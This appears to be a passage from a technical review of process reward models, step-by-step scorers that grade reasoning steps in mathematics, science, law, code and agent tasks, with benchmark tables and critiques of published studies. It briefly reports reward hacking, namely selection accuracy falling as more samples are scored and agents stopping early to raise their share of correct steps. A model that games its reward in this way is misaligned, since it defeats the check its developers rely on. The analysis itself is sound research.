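*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes its problems from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH and the olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Some models split their solutions into many fragments and others wrote a few long paragraphs, so the team had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct redraw the step boundaries while preserving the content. This removes one difference between models that a scorer would face in practice.

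The team chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 400 for GSM8K and 1,000 for each of the other sets. Three annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise then looked for the first mistake in each solution, using a reference solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more annotators until three agreed, and discarded the solution if no three did. It discarded about 30% overall.

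The first three annotators had all agreed on 67% of the remaining flawed solutions for GSM8K, but only 48% of those for Omni-MATH. Some labels on the hardest problems are therefore probably wrong, so even a perfect scorer might not reach 100 there. The discarded solutions may also include many of the hardest cases. Annotators found mistakes in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with right answers, compared with 51.8% of those for the harder Omni-MATH.

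Let $a_e$ be the share of flawed solutions in which a model names the exact step with the first mistake, and $a_c$ the share of sound solutions in which it accepts every step. The F1 score is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c},$$

which stays low if either share is low. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, prompted to act as a judge, passed every sound GSM8K solution but located only 15.5% of the mistakes. The ordinary average of these figures is 57.8, while the F1 score is 26.8.

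### From school problems to olympiads

The first five rows below show scorers that other developers released. Zheng and colleagues trained the sixth on the human labels in PRM800K. The last four rows show language models prompted to find the first mistake.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
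| RLHFlow 8B, Mistral data | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 28.4 |
| RLHFlow 8B, DeepSeek data | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 26.6 |
| Skywork 1.5B | 59.0 | 48.0 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 36.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen 7B, PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
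| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Every model did worse on the olympiad-level sets than on GSM8K, but the larger Skywork scorer fell furthest, from 70.8 to 21.0.

Longer solutions explain only a small part of that fall. Sound solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench, so a scorer has more chances to reject a correct step on OlympiadBench. The Skywork scorer passed 82.9% of the sound GSM8K solutions, which means it accepted about 96% of correct steps if its errors were independent. At that rate it would have passed 73% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, but it passed 31.9%.

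A badly placed threshold is not the main cause either. The team counted a step as wrong if its score from a Skywork scorer fell below a threshold, which they set to the value that worked best on GSM8K. Using the best threshold for OlympiadBench would have raised the larger scorer's result there only from 22.9 to 27.1. If all its scores had simply shifted up or down on harder problems, a new threshold would have recovered most of the loss.

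The scorer trained on PRM800K held up much better, even though its training data included neither the olympiad collections nor solutions by the policies in the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues attribute the other scorers' weakness largely to rollout labels, which are less reliable on hard problems.

A comparison of two scorers built on the same Qwen model supports this. On GSM8K, the one trained on *Math-Shepherd* data scored 62.5 and the one trained on PRM800K scored 68.2. On Omni-MATH the gap was much wider, with scores of 7.7 and 44.3. The *Math-Shepherd* scorer passed 95% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4% of the mistakes. The labels probably explain much of the wider gap, although the *Math-Shepherd* data also contain many grade-school problems, which PRM800K does not.

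Zheng and colleagues also conclude that existing step scorers do worse than prompted language models. This is true of the best prompted models, which are much larger than the scorers, but the prompted open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged between 5.1 and 32.6. The scores for open prompted models also rely on a majority vote over eight checks. With a single check, in which the model always chose its most probable next token, QwQ-32B-Preview's average drops from 71.5 to 49.1, below the PRM800K scorer's 56.5.

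### Has the gap closed?

Later models did much better. The first two rows below show the Qwen team's scorers trained on consensus-filtered labels, and the last column gives the difference between the GSM8K and Omni-MATH scores.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen step scorer, 7B (2025) | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 | 16.1 |
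| Qwen step scorer, 72B (2025) | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 | 16.2 |
| RSP step scorer, 4B (2026) | 73.5 | 71.5 | 60.9 | 57.1 | 65.8 | 16.4 |
| GPRM, generative, 14B (2026) | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted (2025) | 89.3 | 86.5 | 82.1 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 13.3 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted (2025) | 90.2 | 86.5 | 81.2 | 77.0 | 83.7 | 13.2 |

For step scorers, the gap has narrowed from 49.8 points for the larger Skywork scorer and 23.9 for the one trained on PRM800K to about 16 for all three step scorers here. Making the Qwen scorer ten times larger improved every result but didn't reduce the gap. The 72-billion-parameter scorer has the highest average of the three, and *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* still treated the 7-billion-parameter one as the state of the art in mid-2026.

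The RSP scorer comes from Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. For each step, it estimates a probability $\alpha_t$ that the step breaks a sound solution and a probability $\beta_t$ that it repairs a flawed one. The probability that the solution is sound after step *t* is then

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\beta_t.$$

This links every step to the outcome, so the scorer can learn from both final-answer labels and a fifth of the human-labelled solutions in PRM800K. It averaged 58.3 with the step labels alone and 56.2 with the answer labels alone. Gan and colleagues report that their scorer beats the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer on MATH, 71.5 to 67.3. But the 67.3 comes from their own rerun, and the published figure for the Qwen scorer is 77.6, so the lead may reflect a difference in test conditions.

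GPRM (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) is the only model in the table with no gap. It is a generative model that reads the steps both before and after the one it is judging. It has no gap partly because it does poorly on easy problems. On GSM8K, it located 62.3% of the mistakes, compared with 72.0% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer. On Omni-MATH, it located 72.5%, compared with 55.2% for the Qwen scorer. The paper's ProcessBench comparison omits both of the Qwen team's filtered-label scorers, including the larger one, which has a higher average than GPRM.

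Some training methods help most on hard problems. The scorer in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* scored 8 F1 points higher than its prompted underlying model on GSM8K and 14 points higher on the harder OlympiadBench.

### Solutions from stronger policies

ProcessBench mixes solutions from many policies, so it cannot isolate the effect of changing the policy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this effect more directly in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*. They trained scorers on one policy's solutions and used them to choose among a stronger policy's solutions.

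Their labels fall between the soft and hard Monte Carlo labels. If a share *q* of the 16 rollouts from a step succeed, the label is

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\big(1 - q + q\,e^{\eta}\big).$$

The new label is the highest value of expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength 1/η that any policy could achieve from a given step onwards. If four of 16 attempts from that step succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. The new label is 0.48 at η = 2 and 0.86 at η = 10. The researchers used these two values of η for their two sets of training data.

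In the clearest test, the scorers had learned from solutions by DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, which solves 42.8% of MATH problems. The new policy, OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, solved 66.2% of the 500-problem MATH sample in a single attempt. The researchers chose among its solutions by the lowest step score:

| Solutions per problem | Entropy-regularised labels | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
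| 4 | 69.1% | 67.5% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 70.4% | 69.1% | 69.2% |
| 16 | 70.5% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| 32 | 70.3% | 68.8% | 69.6% |
| 64 | 70.4% | 68.3% | 68.8% |

All three scorers did better than a single attempt, so what they had learned from the weaker policy transferred. The paper reports a gain of more than 4 points for all three, but only the scorer with the new labels gained that much. Beyond 16 solutions, extra samples did not help that scorer and lowered the other two scorers' results by about a point each. The paper calls this reward hacking. No policy was learning from the scores, so the fall would have to come from selection alone. The declines are small, but larger than the standard deviations between repeated runs, which were 0.3 to 0.8 points.

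The change of policy may not be the main cause of the decline, because a small scorer can have the same problem on familiar solutions. When a scorer built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored solutions by the same Mistral policy that had supplied its training data, accuracy peaked at 37.0% with 16 solutions and fell to 36.3% with 64. A 3-billion-parameter scorer trained on the same data kept improving, to 41.9%.

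The study also used scorers trained on the Mistral policy's solutions to choose among solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. As the number of samples grew, accuracy rose more slowly than it had on Mistral's own solutions, and it fell when the scorer was an outcome model. The researchers suggest that the scorers marked down steps from which Mistral could not solve the problem but the stronger policy could. That is plausible, though a stronger policy also leaves fewer problems on which better selection could help.

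Reasoning models, which generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, are a harder test for step scorers. Feng and colleagues had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen scorer choose among 8 to 64 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to recent competition problems. The scorer brought little or no benefit and often did worse than majority voting. Letting each model rate its own solutions worked better, but on difficult problems fewer than 10% of the solutions it accepted were correct. Precision can be this low even with a modest false-positive rate, because when correct solutions are rare, the incorrect ones accepted by mistake can far outnumber them.

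Gan and colleagues tested scorers on six policies, averaging accuracy on the MATH sample over choices among 8 to 128 solutions. These are the results for three of them:

| Method of choice | Llama 3 70B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 43.6% | 79.2% | 51.6% |
| Step scorer, PRM800K labels | 57.2% | 79.9% | 46.0% |
| Qwen step scorer, 7B | 60.6% | 82.4% | 61.0% |
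| RSP step scorer | 61.2% | 83.3% | 63.3% |

On the last policy, the scorer trained on PRM800K did worse than choosing at random, but the other two still improved accuracy by 9 to 12 points. Some step scorers therefore still work on a reasoning model's solutions. The policy's single-attempt accuracy of 51.6% is oddly low for a reasoning model, and many of its solutions may have ended before they reached an answer. If so, the test partly measured how well scorers recognise unfinished solutions, which human labels for wrong steps do not teach.

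One way to prepare a scorer for unfamiliar mistakes is to generate them during training. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a generator to write errors the scorer will miss, while training the scorer to catch them. They report that this improved accuracy by an average of 3.4 points over the strongest competing method, and by 5.3 points on tasks unlike the training data.

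### Training on easy problems to improve on hard ones

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, provide the main evidence that a scorer can be useful on problems harder than those it was trained on. They divided the five difficulty levels of the MATH dataset into easy (1 to 3) and hard (4 and 5), and trained both policies and scorers only on the easy levels. The scorers then had to judge solutions at every level. The models were 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a mathematical language model.

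For most of the selection tests, the team trained a combined scorer on human step labels and final answers. The team chose answers by weighted voting, the variant of best-of-N that totals the scores for each answer. One level-5 problem asks for the length of a hallway that a robot crosses in 90 seconds if it takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre. The wrong answer, 36 metres, received 139 votes, and the right answer, 10 metres, received 99. Weighted voting still chose the right answer because its scores added up to 23.7, compared with 11.3 for the wrong one.

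Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and by a wider margin on the hard levels. Even the 7-billion-parameter scorer helped the 34-billion-parameter policy. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the larger policy and scorer reached 52.5% on the whole 500-problem sample, compared with 46.0% for majority voting over 256 solutions. The benefit was greatest in algebra and precalculus and smallest in counting and probability.

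The team also used step scores in reinforcement learning with PPO. The policy received answer checks on easy problems only, while the step scorer also rewarded its work on hard ones. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter policy with the PRM800K data:

| Reward in training | Easy levels | Hard levels |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Answer checks on easy problems | 42.0% | 14.1% |
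| Answer checks on all problems | 42.0% | 10.7% |
| Answer checks on easy problems, step scores on all | 45.4% | 14.9% |

The policy in the last row scores highest at both levels, and it beats the policy that trained with the answers to the hard problems. Most of the improvement was on the easy levels, and the improvement on hard problems is small. Judging from the averages, the sample has 262 hard problems, so the gain from 12.2% to 14.9% is seven more right answers, only two more than the policy trained with answer checks on easy problems gained.

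With *Math-Shepherd* data, the same method raised hard-level accuracy from 14.9% to 16.0%, a gain of three problems. A run with DPO, which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse solutions, reduced it to 10.7% when the pairs included hard problems. The team chose the best checkpoint of each run by its accuracy on 500 other problems from all five levels, so it did use some answers to hard problems. Choosing checkpoints this way could also have hidden a later decline.

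### Why the easy-to-hard scorers succeeded

The selection results look much better than the olympiad results in ProcessBench, for several likely reasons. The best-documented tests used human labels, and the scorer trained on PRM800K also held up best in the original ProcessBench comparison. The rollout labels that Sun and colleagues used covered easier problems, on which such labels are more reliable.

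The step up in difficulty was also smaller. Levels 3 and 4 of MATH belong to the same collection and cover the same topics, whereas Omni-MATH problems are very different from those in GSM8K. Sun and colleagues trained their policy to imitate correct steps from PRM800K, which was also the scorer's training data, so the policy's solutions probably resembled those the scorer had been trained on. They therefore tested harder problems without much of the shift to other models' solutions, at least until reinforcement learning changed the policy's style. In one of their examples, the trained policy began almost every line with "So" and still gave the surface area of a one-cubic-foot cube as 6 square inches instead of 864, as it had before training.

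Ranking solutions is easier than finding their first mistake. In the hallway problem, the average score was 0.24 for solutions with the right answer and 0.08 for those with the wrong one. A threshold of 0.5 on these averages would reject both groups, but the difference was enough to overturn the vote.

Sun and colleagues' step scorer judged 80.4% of individual steps correctly, compared with 64.3% for an outcome model, but it was worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, at 63.5% against 71.7%. In 2026, Gan and colleagues also found that the scorer that was better at judging steps was worse at selecting solutions. A scorer trained on human step labels averaged 56.6 on ProcessBench and 69.1% in their selection tests, compared with 37.6 and 73.9% for one trained only on final answers.

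## Do step scorers work outside mathematics and on long, self-correcting reasoning?

A scorer can often judge a step in a mathematics solution from the text alone, by checking whether it follows from the lines above it. But a step in a legal or medical answer may depend on a fact that isn't in the text, such as what a statute requires. Long reasoning poses a different problem, because a model may make a mistake and later correct it, while many step scorers were trained only on solutions cut off at the first mistake.

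### From mathematics to science, law and code

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters on chat, mathematics and programming. The process reward models learned from rollout labels for the steps of mathematics solutions, but only from final labels for chat and programming. They beat the outcome reward models at both sizes when choosing among 64 solutions to MATH problems.

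The advantage did not carry over consistently to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, or to LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The smaller process model was better than the outcome model on programming and worse on science, while the larger one showed the reverse. This reversal looks more like noise than a consistent failure. Hou and colleagues nevertheless used only outcome models to train their policies, citing this problem.

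Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tested scorers that had learned from mathematics alone. They used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with college-level questions in 14 subjects, and had an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy write 16 solutions to each question. They chose answers by weighted voting, with each solution's lowest step score as its weight. The last two columns show the gain over a plain majority vote, in percentage points:

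| Subject | Majority vote | *Math-Shepherd* scorer | Qwen scorer, PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Psychology | 61.6% | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 |

The scorers helped in physics and chemistry, where many questions involve calculation, but hardly at all in most other subjects. Each subject has at most 150 questions, so a difference of 0.7 points is about one question. Weighted voting also hides how poor a scorer is, because uninformative scores reproduce the majority vote. In best-of-N, which selects an answer by score alone, the mathematics-trained scorers failed to beat majority voting outside mathematics, even in the neighbouring sciences.

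Programming may be an exception. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained one scorer on mathematics and another on code, both starting from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. These are average accuracies over four programming benchmarks:

| Policy | No scorer | Majority vote | Mathematics scorer | Code scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
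| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematics scorer did at least as well as the code scorer in 10 of the 12 combinations of policy and benchmark. This may be partly because the code scorer was weak, since it was trained on labels written by a language model, while the mathematics data included the human labels of PRM800K. But the code scorer's weakness cannot explain why the mathematics scorer also beat majority voting, by 4.6 points for the smallest policy.

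These results conflict less with the other two studies than they appear to, because a program, like a calculation, can be checked line by line without much outside knowledge, and the scorer here was far larger than those of Hou and Zeng. These results give no evidence that it would also have worked on law.

### Training on fourteen subjects

If a scorer lacks knowledge of a subject, an obvious remedy is to train it on that subject. Zeng and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama model solve 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions and a 70-billion-parameter one mark the first bad step in each solution. They then trained a mathematics scorer further on the resulting 84,000 solutions. It beat the mathematics-only scorers in every subject. The headline result is a gain of 7.9 points over majority voting in law, compared with 1.3 for the Qwen scorer. (In the table above, 1.3 is the *Math-Shepherd* scorer's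 gain and the Qwen scorer's is 0.4, so the headline may refer to a different number of solutions.)

The new scorer might only have learned the format of MMLU-Pro questions. To test this, the paper compares a scorer trained on the mathematics questions alone with one trained on an equally large random sample from all subjects. The second was better in the other subjects and slightly better even in mathematics, so the variety of subjects mattered. The starting model mattered too, as a scorer based on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics did worse than the Llama-based one. The paper attributes this to gaps in the Qwen model's general knowledge. *ContextPRM* tries to make such knowledge less important by training a scorer on how coherently each step follows from the others, but this scorer might still give a high score to a coherent legal argument based on the wrong statute.

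None of this shows whether the step labels were necessary, because an outcome model trained on the same solutions might have improved just as much. Lee and colleagues made that comparison using discriminative and generative versions of both outcome and process reward models. In each experiment, all four started from the same language model.

In mathematics, after training on PRM800K, the step scorer generally beat the discriminative outcome model. It was better overall at predicting which ProcessBench solutions had the right answer, though at 7 billion parameters it did slightly worse on the two olympiad-level sets. It was also better at choosing among 16 solutions to each GSM8K or MATH problem, where the outcome model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse than a majority vote.

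The experiment on 14 subjects used Zeng and colleagues' solutions and labels. Here the outcome models had higher F1 scores than the process models at predicting right answers. These are the accuracies when each model chose among 16 solutions:

| Policy | Majority vote | Outcome model | Step scorer | Generative outcome model | Generative process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
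| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |
| Average | 59.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 69.2% | 65.5% |

A step scorer trained on the relevant subjects can work outside mathematics. It beat majority voting by 6.3 points on average, but the discriminative outcome model did just as well without any step labels. Both barely beat majority voting with the strongest policy, which was much larger than the one that wrote their training solutions.

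The amount of training data also mattered. When Lee and colleagues trained separate versions of each model on single subjects, both discriminative models performed much worse, while the generative ones changed little.

The generative outcome model was clearly the best of the four, though it took over 100 times as long per solution as the discriminative models. Lee and colleagues describe the generative process model as uncompetitive, which is fair when it is compared with the generative outcome model, but with 16 solutions it matched the discriminative process model on average. With four solutions, it trailed that model by 60.9% to 62.1%.

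Researchers give three reasons why process reward models lose their advantage: solutions that recover from a mistake, errors that build up over many steps, and unreliable step labels.

### Solutions that recover from a mistake

Suppose the mistaken solution to the coat problem had a sixth step: "Wait, the tax applies to the reduced price, so it is 6 euros and the total is 66." The answer would now be right, but the minimum step score would still be 0.31, from step 3. Using the last score instead would help only if the scorer recognised the correction, and a scorer trained only on steps up to the first mistake has no corrections in its training data. In the 14-subject experiment, using the last score gave an average of 64.5%, slightly worse than using the minimum.

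To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues selected the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. Both kinds of process model were particularly poor at recognising these answers as correct. Increasing the models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters improved the outcome models but made the process models worse.

The outcome models might have done well by memorising the answers to well-known problems. To test this, Lee and colleagues replaced every step except the last with steps from other solutions. The outcome models' results fell sharply, so they had been using the reasoning as well as the answer.

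The test of recovery is less convincing than it seems, because a scorer could get a perfect score by accepting every solution. It uses the same 521 solutions on which the Qwen team had measured how often scorers locate the mistake. A scorer that succeeded in that earlier test by flagging the incorrect step fails this one if it rejects the solution. A scorer that became better at catching mistakes should therefore do worse on the recovery test, as the larger process models did.

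The study also does not separate the 521 solutions by how they reach the right answer. Some may correct the mistake explicitly, while others may succeed by luck or because two errors cancel out. Rejecting a solution is clearly unfair only when it explicitly corrects the mistake.

Explicit corrections may also fix fewer wrong answers than the length of modern reasoning suggests. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after their first candidate answer on five mathematics benchmarks. Training on solutions with a lot of rechecking after the first answer improved accuracy by making the first answer right more often, not by teaching the models to correct wrong ones. The result does not cover mistakes that a model corrects before it has any answer, as in the middle of a long calculation.

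Developers can avoid the first-error convention, but they have to decide what the score should mean. The label correction in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* keeps a wrong step labelled as wrong even when the policy usually recovers from it. This is sensible for locating mistakes, but it makes the minimum step score an even worse guide to whether a solution ends correctly. Gan and colleagues' scorer can represent both the mistake and the recovery because it separately estimates the probability that a step repairs a flawed solution.

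Step scorers do not always penalise rethinking. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a step scorer gave higher scores to responses in which the policy rethought its approach.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose a scorer judges each step correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent. It will judge every step correctly in 82% of ten-step solutions (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), but in only 36% of 50-step solutions. If one rejected step is enough to reject a solution, long correct solutions will often be rejected.

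Lee and colleagues prove a related result about probabilities. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step *t* is right, given that the earlier steps are, and let $r_t$ be the scorer's estimate of it. The log-error of the whole solution's score is

$$\Delta = \log\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t - \log\prod_{t=1}^{T} u_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\log r_t - \log u_t\big),$$

where *T* is the number of steps. The theorem says that

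$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T,$$

so the expected squared log-error grows at least linearly with length. It needs these assumptions:

- A right final step means that every earlier step was right, so a solution never recovers from a mistake.
- The solution's score is the product of its step scores.
- Across the solution, the errors in the log-scores vary around their expected values with an average variance of at least σ².
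- Errors more than *k* steps apart are uncorrelated, and the covariance of closer ones is never below −ρ. This limits how far neighbouring errors can cancel out.
- σ² is greater than 2*k*ρ, which makes the bound positive.

With invented values of σ² = 0.01, *k* = 1 and ρ = 0.002, the bound is 0.006*T*. For ten steps, the root-mean-square log-error is at least 0.24, or a factor of about 1.3. For 50 steps, it is at least 0.55, or a factor of about 1.7.

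The second assumption does not match the experiments, in which the step scorer rated each solution by its lowest step score. Errors do not add up in a minimum, so the theorem does not apply. If no log-score is off by more than 0.1, the log of the lowest score is within 0.1 of the log of the true lowest probability, however many steps the solution has. But the chance that at least one correct step gets a very low score does grow with length, so the 98% calculation still applies.

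The variance assumption is also awkward, because it concerns variation in the scores for a fixed solution. A trained step scorer gives the same text the same scores every time, so the variation would have to come from elsewhere, such as differences between training runs.

For outcome models, the paper gives an upper bound that does not depend on length. But the proof assumes that the variance of their log-error is bounded regardless of length, so the contrast between the two kinds of model is largely assumed. An outcome model also has to process the longer text, and the proof does not show that it scores a 50-step solution as reliably as a five-step one.

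The experimental evidence is mixed. Lee and colleagues sorted the MMLU-Pro solutions into eight groups by length, from 1–2 steps to 14–162 steps. As length increased, the F1 scores of both process models fell considerably compared with those of the outcome models. This agrees with the simple calculation, because Lee and colleagues accepted only solutions that scored above 0.5.

For best-of-N, they compared the average number of steps in each subject with the gain over majority voting:

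| Model | Correlation between length and gain |
|---|---|
| Outcome model | 0.316 |
| Step scorer | −0.058 |
| Generative outcome model | 0.399 |
| Generative process model | −0.608 |

The paper takes this as evidence that length harms selection by both process models, but the step scorer's correlation of −0.058 over 14 subjects is practically zero. A general drop in the scores of long solutions may also barely change how solutions to the same question rank, since they are often similar in length.

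### Step labels outside mathematics

Hiring lawyers and doctors as annotators is expensive, so a language model labelled the solutions for the 14 subjects. Zeng and colleagues checked a sample from 30 questions by hand. They agreed with 83% of the model's verdicts that a solution was fully correct and 70% of its verdicts that a solution contained a bad step. They estimate that about 75% of all solutions are labelled correctly.

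The labelling model saw the correct answer and a list of criteria. When it had neither, agreement on the solutions it had called correct fell from 83% to 7%. The labels evidently depended heavily on the answer and criteria, and the step labels may partly reflect whether the final answer was right. That would help explain why a scorer trained on them did about as well as an outcome model.

The criteria also cause a problem for long reasoning because they count a step as bad if it is wrong, is hard to verify or leads to a dead end. If a model tries an approach, finds that it fails and moves on to a better one, its first attempt would get a bad label, and the training data would leave out everything after that attempt.

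To test the effect of bad labels, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K. The step scorer's results on GSM8K were highly sensitive to the flips, while the generative process model was more robust. Random flips only roughly imitate a language model's mistakes, which are likely to follow a pattern that a scorer can learn.

A more direct test replaced about 60% of the MMLU-Pro step labels with labels from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. With 16 solutions from the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the step scorer's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for the outcome model. With two or four solutions, it did not improve. Better labels might therefore give step scorers a small lead outside mathematics, though Gemini's labels surely contain mistakes too.

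The labels also reduced the generative process model's training data, which included a written check only if it agreed with the label on every step up to the first mistake. This rule kept 28% of the checks, compared with 51% for the generative outcome model, and removed those for long solutions most often. Lee and colleagues attribute the model's weak results to this loss. However, a looser rule that kept 46% of the checks raised its accuracy by only 0.6 points, so most of the gap must have another cause.

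### Right answers as the standard

All these comparisons are based on final answers, so they penalise a step scorer for rejecting a flawed solution that reaches the right answer. The Qwen team's best-of-N tests do the same.

One of the paper's training examples shows how this can happen. The question is whether a shopper must warn a stranger about a display case that is about to fall. The solution rules out one option on the false ground that Good Samaritan laws protect people from liability for *failing* to help, when they actually protect people who do help. The option is still wrong and the final answer is right, so the example trains the generative outcome model to accept the solution. The written check misreads the false sentence as the true rule and approves it. A careful step scorer should reject this solution, and would lose a point for it in the test.

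Multiple-choice questions probably make flawed solutions with right answers more common, since a random guess among ten options is right one time in ten. MMLU-Pro has no human step labels, so we can't tell how many of the step scorer's apparent errors were correct judgments. Flawed solutions with right answers are also common on ProcessBench's hardest problems, which may be why the larger step scorer did worse on the olympiad-level sets.

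The training labels also differed between the two experiments. In the 14 subjects, Lee and colleagues trained the outcome model to predict whether the final answer was right, which is what the test measures. In mathematics, they trained it to predict whether *every step* was right, because PRM800K has human labels for this. This gave the outcome model an advantage in the 14 subjects that it lacked in mathematics, which could account for some of the difference between the results.

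The objection weakens the study's explanations more than its main finding. People who only want right answers to exam questions still have little reason to pay for step labels, but the study doesn't show which kind of model to use when legal or medical reasoning must be sound. In the first version of the paper, Lee and colleagues also warned that results for tasks with checkable answers might not apply to open-ended writing.

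### Agents' actions

An agent that uses software tools to search databases, book flights or send messages also works in steps, but it cannot always undo them. It can correct a wrong tax calculation in the next line, but it cannot unsend a message to the wrong customer. Treating the first serious mistake as decisive therefore makes more sense for these agents than in mathematics.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, 2026) provides human labels for 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts at such tasks. The annotators agreed on 89.1% of their labels. Current models had difficulty distinguishing wrong actions from neutral ones, which neither help nor harm. For example, an extra search may turn out to be wasteful or necessary, and the text up to that point often isn't enough to tell which.

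Weaker policies also had a misleadingly high share of correct steps, because they stopped early, which left fewer chances for error. Rewarding that share would encourage agents to stop early, much as the minimum rule encouraged empty replies in mathematics. However, step-level signals added information that outcome supervision lacked and significantly improved results when an agent had several attempts. This result favours process supervision more than the one for exam questions did.

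*ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests whether models can pick the correct action from a pair. Each case contains the history so far, information about the available tools, a correct action and a plausible wrong one. Some cases isolate a single error, and others come from complete attempts in which several errors accumulated. The benchmark compares general language models, general process reward models and process reward models specialised in tool use. Their results differed clearly, and those of the specialised models were promising, which is consistent with Zeng and colleagues' finding that training on the relevant subjects helped.

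## Do scorers that write out their reasoning avoid these weaknesses?

Generative process reward models, which write a check of each step before judging it, are the main proposed alternative to step scorers. Their developers expect that working through a calculation will catch mistakes that a single pass through a network misses. They also expect these models to need fewer step labels and cope better with new subjects, because the models can use what they learned about reasoning before they saw any of those labels. People can also read the check to see what the supposed mistake is.

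### From a written check to a score

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, describe a model that checks steps in words and in code. (It is not the GPRM of the ProcessBench comparison.) For each step, the model writes an analysis and then a short Python program to test the step. A computer runs the program and adds the output to the text. The model then answers whether the step is correct, and its probability for "Yes" is the score:

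$$r_t = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, s_{1:t}, v_{1:t}, f_{1:t}),$$

where $v_{1:t}$ are the analyses and programs for steps 1 to *t*, and $f_{1:t}$ are the programs' outputs.

For step 3 of the coat problem, the model might write in its analysis that the tax applies to the reduced price. The program would compute 10% of 60 and print 6, and "Yes" might get a probability of 0.04. The model samples its text, so a second check might score 0.10, and a third might score 0.85 because the model misses the mistake. The average of the three is 0.33, which is below the threshold of 0.5. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) had earlier used the same averaging over several written checks.

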